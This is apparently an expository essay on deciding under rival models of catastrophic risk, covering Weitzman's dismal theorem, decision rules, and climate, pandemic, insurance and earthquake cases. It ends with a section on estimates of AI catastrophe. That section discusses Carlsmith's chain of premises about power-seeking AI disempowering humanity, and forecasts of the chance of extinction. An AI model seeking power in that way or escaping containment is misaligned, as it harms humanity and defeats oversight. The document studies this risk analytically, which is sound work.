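$$f(y) \propto \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{s}\, e^{-(y-\mu)^2/2s^2}\; s^{-(n+k)}\, e^{-nv/2s^2}\, ds \;\propto\; \left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{nv}\right)^{-(n+k)/2}.$$

This is a Student t distribution with $n+k-1$ degrees of freedom. Its density falls as $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, so the tail is heavy. With $k = 1$ and ten observations, a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 940 times as likely as under a normal distribution. With 100 observations it is only four times as likely, but a value more than ten standard deviations above is still over six million times as likely. With more data, the heavy part of the tail begins further out but does not disappear.

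### The dismal theorem and its critics

Weitzman then asked what such a tail does to economic decisions. Set present consumption at 1 and let $Y$ be the logarithm of future consumption, after any damage from climate change. Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is consumption and $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one certain extra unit in the future is then

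$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\, dy,$$

where $\beta$ is a discount factor. If $f$ is normal with known spread, this is finite. If $f$ is a Student t, it is infinite, because $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially as consumption falls towards zero while $f(y)$ shrinks only as a power.

The dismal theorem generalises this result beyond the normal distribution. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out its assumptions:

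- People remain averse to risk as consumption approaches zero.
- The growth of consumption has a distribution with an unknown scale, $s$.
- The prior for $s$ falls only as a power of $s$, and the number of observations is finite.

Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He assumed that consumption cannot fall below a floor, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. He proved that $E[M]$ grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation does. With a risk aversion of 2, valuing civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption per person puts the floor at 1% of present consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the floor at 0.1%. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on where the analyst cuts off the worst cases, and that data cannot settle where to do so.

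The climate economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He thought the assumed utility function was unrealistic because it implies spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. He also argued that evidence can bound the uncertain parameter, climate sensitivity. In ice cores covering 400,000 years, temperature rises by about 11 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. This figure overstates climate sensitivity because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so he proposed cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C.

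The cut-off removes the infinity, but Weitzman's practical concern remains because nobody knows how much damage 10 °C of warming would do. Nordhaus also examined the largest falls in national output between 1950 and 2007 and found a tail too thin for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence here, since none of those falls came from a worldwide catastrophe.

Weitzman and Nordhaus's most useful disagreement was about how to combine studies. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity, which gave a 5% chance of more than 7 °C. Nordhaus objected that if the studies contain independent information, combining them should narrow the range, just as pooling two samples gives a more precise estimate than either alone. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that the best method was unclear, but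 replied that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models, not repeated observations from one model. An analyst should multiply the likelihoods of independent evidence, as Sherwood and colleagues later did, and average the predictions of rival models, but most real collections of studies contain both.

The climate scientist James Annan raised a more basic objection in BlueSkiesResearch's *Marty Weitzman* (2019). The Student t arises when someone estimates the spread of a distribution from samples of it. Climate sensitivity is a single unknown number, which scientists do not estimate by sampling a "distribution of climate sensitivity". They attach an uncertainty to each analysis according to how the observations were made, and the resulting tail may be heavy or thin.

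Annan is right that the theorem does not make a heavy tail inevitable for climate sensitivity, but the tail could still be heavy. Millner takes the tail that Roe and Baker derived from feedbacks, adds damages that grow with the square of temperature, and finds that expected losses are infinite if risk aversion is above 1.5. But that tail depends on what is assumed about feedbacks close to the runaway point. Millner thinks the strongest objections are to the utility function, because other reasonable functions keep the expected loss finite. The analyst then has to decide how bad the worst outcome would be, which is partly an ethical question.

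### The chance that the analysis is wrong

So far the weights have covered only the models on the list. Ord and colleagues add the possibility that the whole analysis contains a mistake. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe that a safety report gives, $w$ the chance that the report is flawed, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then

$$(1-w)\,p + w\,q.$$

The report gives only $p$, the probability of catastrophe if its analysis is sound. Suppose $p$ is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. This is a linear pool in which one component is the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

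Serious errors are common enough to matter when estimating small risks. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Dosing errors on hospital drug charts occur at a rate of 1% to 2%, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance of creating dangerous "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed.

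That analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but any living observer would see that the Earth had survived, however high the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The case supports the claim that flaws are common, but most flaws do not hide a catastrophic risk.

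The method's weak point is $q$, because a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. One worry is that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. The argument is strongest when someone has seriously proposed a mechanism and the reported probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With a figure that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance of an error.

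Additional arguments reduce the chance that a safety conclusion is wrong if they can fail independently. Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they were stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Making the calculation in one argument more precise would have helped much less.

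### Models with common ancestors

Models also need to be independent for their agreement to mean much. If $N$ models have errors of equal size and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. *Forecast combinations* notes that linear pools usually ignore such correlations, and that a pool of overconfident experts can stay overconfident if they all think alike.

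Giving every model equal weight can favour whichever approach has been copied most. Suppose nine teams adapt the same model and put the chance of an extreme event at 1 in a million, while a tenth team builds its own model and puts it at 1 in 100. Weighting the ten teams equally gives about 1 in 1,000, while weighting the two approaches equally gives about 1 in 200. Neither rule is always right, because the nine teams may have copied the model for good reasons, but the analyst should find out where the models came from before counting them.

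Models can also share an assumption, which is harder to notice than shared code. All three of Medina and Wei's formulas treat the 45 years of storm losses as draws from one unchanging distribution, yet the five costliest years have all come since 2011. If losses are rising, all three formulas may underestimate losses in the coming decades, and no weighted average of them will correct that.

### Models nobody has thought of

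Kyle Stanford's argument about unconceived theories, mentioned at the start, concerns a more extreme version of this problem, in which nobody has thought of the right model. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues point out that his estimates left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Even a careful average over every cooling model of the time would have been badly wrong. But many geologists thought the rocks had needed much longer to form. Such a conflict between independent kinds of evidence is one of the few signs that the right model is missing from the list.

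An analyst can reserve some weight $w$ for a missing model. If the listed models together give a probability $p$ and the missing one would give $q$, the total is again $(1-w)p + wq$. The history of a field is a rough guide to $w$, although past failures may overstate the chance of another in a mature science, but it says almost nothing about $q$. Suppose the listed models give a probability of 1 in a million and the analyst reserves 1% for a missing model. The total is then about 1 in 500,000 if $q$ is 1 in 10,000, and about 1 in 10,000 if $q$ is 1 in 100.

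## Deciding when the models remain unresolved

A decision-maker who cannot tell which model is right does not have to average them. Economists call uncertainty about which probabilities are right ambiguity (this is different from the classifier measure of the same name). Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than black there should prefer that urn when betting on black.

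Several decision rules accept a whole set of models. They can give different answers to the same problem.

### One choice under five rules

Suppose a project could cause a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Model A gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.01% and model B gives it 2%. Proceeding costs nothing apart from the risk. A safeguard costs 6 and removes 70% of the risk, and stopping the project costs 10 and removes all of it. Let $L_k(a)$ be the expected loss from action $a$ if model $k$ is right:

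| Action | Loss under A | Loss under B | Average with 10% weight on B | Average with 50% weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.1 | 20 | 2.1 | 10.05 |
| Add the safeguard | 6.03 | 12 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

**Expected loss** uses the linear pool of the models. With a weight $w_k$ on each model, the rule is

$$\min_a \sum_k w_k L_k(a).$$

The rule selects proceeding when B has 10% weight and the safeguard when B has 50%. The choice changes at weights of about 43% and 66%, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the action. The main objection is that the data may not supply the weights the rule needs. The rule also treats a well-supported probability of 1% the same as a 1% that comes from averaging very different models.

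**Maxmin expected utility** needs no weights. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced it in 1989 to account for choices like Ellsberg's, as *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Stated in terms of losses, it is

$$\min_a \max_k L_k(a).$$

The largest expected losses are 20, 12 and 10, so the rule selects stopping. The rule is less extreme than planning for the worst outcome, because it still averages over outcomes within each model. The argument for it is that it guarantees a limit on expected loss whichever model in the set is right. The objection is that only the worst model counts. The rule would select stopping even if a thousand good models agreed with A and only one agreed with B.

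**Smooth ambiguity aversion**, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, is a compromise. It keeps the weights but gives extra importance to models with large expected losses:

$$\min_a \sum_k w_k\,\varphi\bigl(L_k(a)\bigr),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function that gets steeper as losses grow. With $\varphi(L) = e^{\zeta L}$, a higher $\zeta$ means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. Each action can then be compared with the certain loss that would be equally bad. With 10% weight on B, these are:

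| Aversion $\zeta$ | Proceed | Safeguard | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (expected loss) | 2.1 | 6.6 | 10 | Proceed |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 10 | Proceed |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 10 | Safeguard |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 10 | Stop |

The rule can reproduce any degree of caution between expected loss and the worst case, but the decision-maker has to choose both the weights and $\zeta$. Here, a modest change in $\zeta$ changes the action.

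**Minimax regret** compares each action with the best one available under the same model. The difference is the regret, and the rule minimises the largest regret:

$$\min_a \max_k \Bigl[L_k(a) - \min_b L_k(b)\Bigr].$$

| Action | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Add the safeguard | 5.93 | 2 | 5.93 |
| Stop | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |

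The regret rule selects the safeguard. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* describes regret as a measure of how close an action comes to the best one, so the rule favors an action that is never far from the best. Unlike the worst-case rule, it counts the losses from needless caution.

The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose an alternative technology becomes available, with a loss of 15 if A is right but only 1 if B is right. Its largest regret is 14.9, so the rule rejects it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss under B from 10 to 1, which raises the safeguard's largest regret to 11. Stopping's largest regret is still 9.9, so the rule now selects stopping.

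**Robust control**, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics, starts from one reference model $q$ and allows for the possibility that it is somewhat wrong. An imaginary opponent picks the probabilities $p$ that do the most harm, but pays a penalty for moving away from $q$:

$$\min_a \max_p \bigl\{E_p[\text{loss}] - \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\bigr\} = \min_a\; \theta \log E_q\!\left[e^{\text{loss}/\theta}\right].$$

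The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. As $\theta$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary expected loss, as *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains. A related version, which *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes, sets a maximum distance and takes the worst case within it. With model A as the reference, the penalised version gives:

| Penalty $\theta$ | Opponent's probability of catastrophe if the project proceeds | Proceed | Safeguard | Stop |
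|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 150 | 7.3% | 11.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 69% | 116 | 57 | 10 |

This method is attractive because the decision-maker need not list every rival model. But $\theta$ is hard to set for rare catastrophes. Halving it from 200 to 100 changes the choice from proceeding to stopping and raises the implied probability of catastrophe from below model B's figure to 69%, a level no evidence in the example supports.

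### Climate policy without weights

In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) applied minimax regret to the disagreement between climate models. They considered six policies, each the best under one of six models. They avoided averaging the models because nobody has a convincing way to weight them. A model that has matched past climate will not necessarily predict future climate well.

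DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, added disagreement about the discount rate, which determines how much future costs count today. Climate data cannot settle this disagreement, because the rate depends partly on how much weight people think later generations deserve. They combined the six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7% to make 42 possible states of the world. They then took the best policy for each state, plus the option of doing nothing, and calculated the regret of these 43 policies in every state.

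They repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In all nine, minimax regret selected a policy designed for a discount rate of 2% and for one of the three most sensitive climate models. In seven of the nine, peak warming stayed below 2 °C even if the most sensitive model was right. In the other two, which used the highest cost of cutting emissions, it reached 2.2 and 2.7 °C.

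The low discount rate results partly from how the method measures regret. In one version of the economic model, doing nothing costs 42% of the discounted value of all future world output at a rate of 1%, but only 0.8% at a rate of 5%. Measured this way, mistakes are far more expensive at low rates, which pulls the choice towards policies that suit those rates. Someone who thinks 5% is correct has little reason to accept the result as neutral. The model is also deliberately simple, with damage that rises as the square of temperature and no sudden thresholds.

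In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) still prefers minimax regret to averaging the models or to the "extreme conservatism" of worst-case rules. He acknowledges that the 2022 analysis left out important uncertainties, including the path of emissions without a climate policy and the shape of the damage curve.

### School closures in a pandemic

By the end of April 2020, 191 countries had closed their schools because of COVID-19, although there was no evidence yet on how much the virus spread among children at school. Closures might slow the epidemic, but they could also keep health workers at home with their children. *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to explain how decision rules could help. The paper distinguishes uncertainty within a model, such as chance variation in who infects whom, from uncertainty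 across models and uncertainty about whether any of the models is adequate.

They suggest that policymakers reach a tentative decision using whatever advice and intuition they have, then check whether a formal rule would justify it. They do not recommend one rule for everyone, but if no rule justifies the decision, policymakers should think again. A formal justification also helps later, when an inquiry or the residents of a locked-down neighbourhood ask for reasons.

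This is a realistic use of the theory, but the check is weak if policymakers can choose the rule after seeing what it recommends. In the example above, each of the three actions has a rule that supports it. In Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy*, Hansen warns about "the policy maker of one model", who finds a model that supports a preferred course and becomes overconfident. The same can happen with decision rules, so policymakers should commit to one in advance.

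### Insurers and disagreeing hurricane models

Insurers routinely face ambiguity. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) studied how an insurer should price hurricane cover when its models give different forecasts. A 2007 assessment for Florida used 972 models. Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling company, averages 13 models. Some of these extrapolate from past landfalls, while others predict storms in the Atlantic and then estimate how many will reach the coast. The models also differ in how they explain why hurricanes were less frequent in the 1970s and 1980s. Some attribute the lull to a natural cycle, which means it could return, while others attribute it to particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, which means it may not.

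The storm record is too short to show which model is right. The main database has about 300 storms that struck the American coast, a third of them major, and at most 120 years of it are usable. But British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to fail no more than once in 200 years. Insurers told the researchers that they sometimes multiply the average probability by a safety factor, but that they have no principled way to choose the factor.

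Roussos and colleagues propose the "confidence approach", which Brian Hill developed, and illustrate it with ten imaginary models. The insurer wants to sell one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year:

1. Start from the best-scoring model, which gives a probability of 0.70%.
2. Add the other models in order of score, so that the range of probabilities widens. With five models it is 0.68% to 0.76%, and with all ten it is 0.61% to 0.92%.
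3. Sort the ranges into low, medium and high confidence. The insurer sets the boundary for high confidence at nine models, because the modellers distrust the eighth, which they built for another region.
4. Rate the stakes from 0 to 1. This contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on the decision, so the rating is 0.75.
5. Look up the confidence that such stakes require. This insurer has decided in advance that stakes between 0.6 and 0.9 need medium confidence, so it uses the narrowest medium range, 0.68% to 0.76%.
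6. Apply a decision rule to that range. The worst-case rule uses 0.76%.

The minimum price is the expected payout plus the $5,000 a year it costs to hold $100,000 in reserve. That comes to $5,760, compared with $5,720 if the insurer uses the models' average probability and $6,440 if it doubles that average to be safe. If 20 contracts share the reserve, the prices fall to $1,010, $970 and $1,690.

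The method makes the amount of caution depend on the stakes and keeps scientific judgements separate from the insurer's attitude to risk. But the ten models' estimates differ by a factor of only 1.5, and the insurer trusts its ranking of the models. Roussos and colleagues discuss what an insurer can do without a trusted ranking. It can build the ranges around the models' average or, in the worst case, treat even the full range of the models as low confidence. A high-stakes decision then needs a range of probabilities wider than any model supports, possibly from 0 to 1. This is the likely situation for an unprecedented catastrophe, and the worst-case rule would then forbid almost anything that carries a risk.

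Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, extends the approach to capital reserves. An insurer that requires the chance of ruin to stay below $\kappa$ would hold the smallest amount $x$ for which

$$P_k(\text{loss} > x) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every model } k \text{ in the chosen set}.$$

In his example with three models and a limit of 0.2%, this takes about $10 million. A less cautious reinsurer that uses only one of the models would need $8 million, so both companies can gain if the reinsurer takes over part of the risk. Such a trade is possible only if someone can bear the loss, which rules it out for a global catastrophe.

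### Logic trees for earthquakes

Engineers who assess earthquake hazards have used logic trees to deal with rival models since the 1980s. Each fork is an open scientific question, such as the largest possible earthquake on a fault or how quickly shaking weakens with distance. Experts put a weight on every branch, and the weights at each fork add up to one. A path through the tree is a complete model, and its weight is the product of its branch weights. The analyst calculates the yearly chance of strong shaking for every path and reports the average and the spread. Assessments for nuclear plants often have thousands of paths and use formal procedures for questioning the experts.

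Here is a small invented tree with two forks. The weights are 60% and 40% for the largest earthquake, and 50% each for how shaking travels:

| Largest earthquake | Shaking | Weight | Yearly chance of exceeding the design limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Weaker | 30% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Smaller | Stronger | 30% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Larger | Weaker | 20% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Larger | Stronger | 20% | 1 in 500 |

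The average is about 1 in 1,900, but the median is 1 in 20,000. Engineers have long argued about which to use for design. The average is the right one for calculating expected loss, and it depends mostly on the most pessimistic branches. Those branches hardly affect the median, so it can hide a danger that many experts take seriously. A regulator who wants more caution than the average provides can use a high percentile instead.

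A logic tree cannot correct for a missing branch. At Tohoku, giving even 10% weight to the corner magnitude of 9.3 would have implied a magnitude-9 earthquake about every 3,500 years, whereas a tree with only the lower corner magnitude would have implied practically none.

### What waiting is worth

Evidence that distinguishes between the models can help more than a better decision rule. In the example with 50% weight on each model, the safeguard is the best available action, with an expected loss of 9.0. If the decision-maker could first learn which model is right, they would proceed under A and stop under B, for an expected loss of 5.05. Perfect information would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 4, and waiting for it makes sense if the delay adds less than that.

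A study that identifies the right model 80% of the time is worth less than a perfect one. With equal weights on the models, it is worth about 2. With 10% weight on B, it is worth nothing to someone minimising expected loss, because a result in favour of B raises B's weight only to 31%, and proceeding is still the best action. Before paying for a study, a decision-maker should therefore check whether any possible result would change the action.

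Waiting usually provides little evidence. If the probabilities in the example are yearly, a quiet year lowers the weight on B from 50% to only 49.5%. The record can come to favour B only after a catastrophe, which takes 50 years on average if B is right. Useful evidence has to come from sources that don't require a catastrophe, as it did from plate motion and the ice ages.

The chosen action can also prevent learning. Someone who stops the project because of model B never collects the data that might refute B. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* describes this problem in economics, where different policies can each look justified by the data they generate. More experiments could help, but large ones can be very costly and the results of small ones may not apply elsewhere.

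Worst-case rules can undervalue information. Even with perfect information, the largest expected loss in the example is still 10, because the decision-maker would stop if B turned out to be right. A strict worst-case planner would therefore place no value on learning which model is right, although this could save 9.9. Under minimax regret, the same information is worth up to 5.93. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued more generally that aversion to ambiguity can lead people to avoid information, and took this as a reason to doubt that such aversion is rational.

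### Which models to admit

Bradley points out that all the rules based on sets of probabilities leave open how large the set should be. A small set gives precise advice that may be wrong, while a large one gives advice that is safe under many models but may be too cautious to use. The worst-case rule's choice depends on the most pessimistic model in the set. In the example, the rule would select proceeding if the highest probability were below 0.86%, the safeguard if it were between 0.86% and 1.33%, and stopping if it were higher.

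Adding a model can make the worst-case rule less cautious about the catastrophe. Suppose a third model assigns the same risk as A but puts the loss from stopping at 30, because the project would have prevented other harms. The rule then selects the safeguard instead of stopping.

*Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the best limit on total carbon dioxide emissions. It combined five models of the cost of cutting emissions with two models of climate damage, a levels model and a growth model. The worst-case rule has a reputation for precaution, but it gave a looser limit than a plain average of the ten combinations did, and so allowed more warming. This was largely because one of the five cost models, AIM, projected much higher costs than the others.

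Ghirri and colleagues also tried a rule from *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). The rule extends robust control from one reference model to a set, and it allows for probabilities outside the set but penalises them according to their distance from the nearest model in it. It led to tighter limits than the worst-case rule, and to net-zero emissions by 2050 when the researchers assumed a strong fear that every model was wrong. This was because uncertainty about damage grows rapidly with warming. When they fixed the damage estimates at their central values, the recommended policy became noticeably looser. The rule therefore still depends on the listed models to show where the large unknown losses are.

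Averages also depend on which models are listed, but adding one changes them less abruptly when the harm is moderate. Adding a model with a 10% chance of catastrophe and giving it 1% weight raises the expected loss from proceeding by about 1, whereas the worst-case rule would then require stopping whatever the other models imply. If the catastrophe cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, that 1% weight would by itself add about 1,000 to the expected loss from proceeding, a hundred times the cost of stopping. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, describes a calculation of this kind by the economist Simon Dietz, who allowed for very large climate losses but capped them at 99% of consumption. Dietz estimated the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $224 to $378, compared with about $43 in a US government estimate that used the same economic model with a higher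 discount rate.

Frank argues that scientific advisers have a duty to disclose catastrophic possibilities, because leaving out a model that predicts catastrophe is a choice about which error to risk. The same applies to whoever decides which estimates count towards a safety threshold for AI. Decision-makers can exclude models that are not reliable enough or that lie too far from the best one, but Bradley warns that such filters can be arbitrary. Fixing the filter before anyone knows which action it favours helps, as does publishing what the decision would be with and without the most influential model.

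## Estimates of AI catastrophe and how assessments use them

No AI catastrophe is on record, so nobody can fit a curve to past ones. Most estimates come from an argument instead. The analyst either breaks the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, or lists separate ways it could come about, and puts a probability on each item. This layout can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The total is

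$$0.7^6 \approx 12\%.$$

Now suppose there are six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, and any one of them is enough:

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%.$$

The second analyst gives every item a much lower probability and ends up with four times the risk.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known argument of the first kind is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimates the probability that AI systems that plan ahead, understand their strategic position and outperform people at important tasks will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first four probabilities below are Carlsmith's, as Hadshar lists them, and the last follows from his total of about 5%.

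| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing damage of, say, more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
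| They disempower nearly all of humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | about 38% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. Several reviewers put their own numbers into the chain and got very different answers.

Critics, including the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, think that splitting the risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities pushes estimates down. They say people are reluctant to write 90% or 95% for anything so speculative. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90%, the total is 53%, but someone who gives each step 70% gets 12%. People also forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. If companies have deployed dangerous systems, they are probably less careful than we thought, so the later steps should look more likely. Soares also thinks that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.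 If survival needs six successes, each with a 70% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 88%.

A list of routes has the opposite bias. Someone who thinks 2% sounds overconfident and writes 10% for each of six routes raises the total from 11% to 47%. The routes may also share a cause, such as a failure to make AI systems safe, which would make the total lower than the formula for independent routes gives. Defenders of the chain add that humanity has usually got through dangers without a complete plan, and that people who predict disaster tend to underestimate how others respond to warnings.

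People who met to work through Carlsmith's premises also found that the fourth probability is hard to estimate as a single number, because it has to average over different worlds in which the third premise is true. Some developers might build safe systems anyway and use them for defence, early accidents might have provoked a strong response, or a dangerous system might appear without warning.

### Uncertainty about each step

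In 2022 a health economist argued that the usual way of multiplying such chains overstates the risk. He asked 42 people who follow the subject for a probability at each step, this time assuming that advanced AI is invented. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each using one respondent's answer for each step, though the respondent could differ between steps. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. His headline figure, a geometric average of the odds, was 1.6%.

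When the probabilities of several steps are multiplied together, low estimates affect the result more than high ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise it. The economist concluded that the risk was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts thought.

But the 1.6% depends on two choices about averaging. The comments under his essay contain the figures needed to separate them:

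| | Geometric average | Arithmetic average |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed at random between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |

Mixing different people's answers assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be pessimistic about the next. In one commenter's extreme example, one person puts 10% on each of six steps and another puts 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we draw each step's answer at random from the two of them, the average is 2.6%. Mixing is reasonable if people's errors at different steps are unrelated, but not if the optimist and the pessimist each have a consistent picture of the world. The economist found more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving how hard it is to make AI safe, and judged it too weak to change his conclusion. In the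 table, this correlation accounts for nearly half of the arithmetic average.

The larger drop comes from the geometric average. If we treat each respondent's answers as a rival model and want the overall chance of catastrophe, the linear pool is the right method, as it was for earthquakes, and it gives 17.3%. That figure is only as reliable as the sample, which consists of people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk.

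A later modelling project showed why greater uncertainty is no reason to feel safer. It started from Carlsmith's 5% and widened the uncertainty about every step. The median fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. For two uncertain steps $x$ and $y$,

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \mathrm{cov}(x,y),$$

so if the steps are independent, the mean of the product depends only on the means of the steps. If pessimism about one step goes with pessimism about the other, the covariance is positive and the mean is higher. The economist had borrowed his method from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations. There the question was how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one, and wider uncertainty really does raise that probability. An expected loss depends on the mean.

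The structural objection is that he varied the numbers but kept the chain of steps to catastrophe. If survival instead requires solving six problems, the same extra uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, so catastrophe looks more likely. He tried merging some steps, which left the geometric average largely unchanged, but every version he tested was still a chain. He accepted that the structure needed its own analysis.

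His simulations are more useful for finding where people disagree. The self-described experts in his survey were more worried than the other respondents almost entirely because of one step, whether people could contain a misaligned AI. The experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two. Evidence on that step would better distinguish the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones than evidence on most other steps.

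### An attempt to combine rival arguments

The modelling project also tried to combine competing arguments in one interactive model. Users enter probabilities for Carlsmith's steps and can add the reviewers' answers. They then rate some broader considerations, for example that a more intelligent species tends to displace others, that past predictions of extinction have failed, and that forecasts of transformative technology have often been wrong. Finally, they decide how much weight to give each source.

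These last weights affect the result considerably. If a chain gives 10% and broader considerations give 1%, their weighted average is 7.8% when the chain has three times the weight and 5.5% when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

This is pooling with visible weights that anyone can change. However, the published version contained only one detailed model. Its builders discussed adding another in which survival needs several successes, but had not done so. A user could therefore reduce the chain's influence but could not see what a model with the opposite structure would imply.

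### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The alternative is to ask people for the total and let them reach it by any method. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. Because forecasts reaching to 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded long-range forecasts according to how well participants predicted one another's answers.

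These were the median forecasts for AI, where "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humans die within five years and "extinction" that fewer than 5,000 people remain:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise report that neither side materially moved the other.

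Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold difference remained. In a follow-up project, sceptical and worried forecasters agreed much more closely about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

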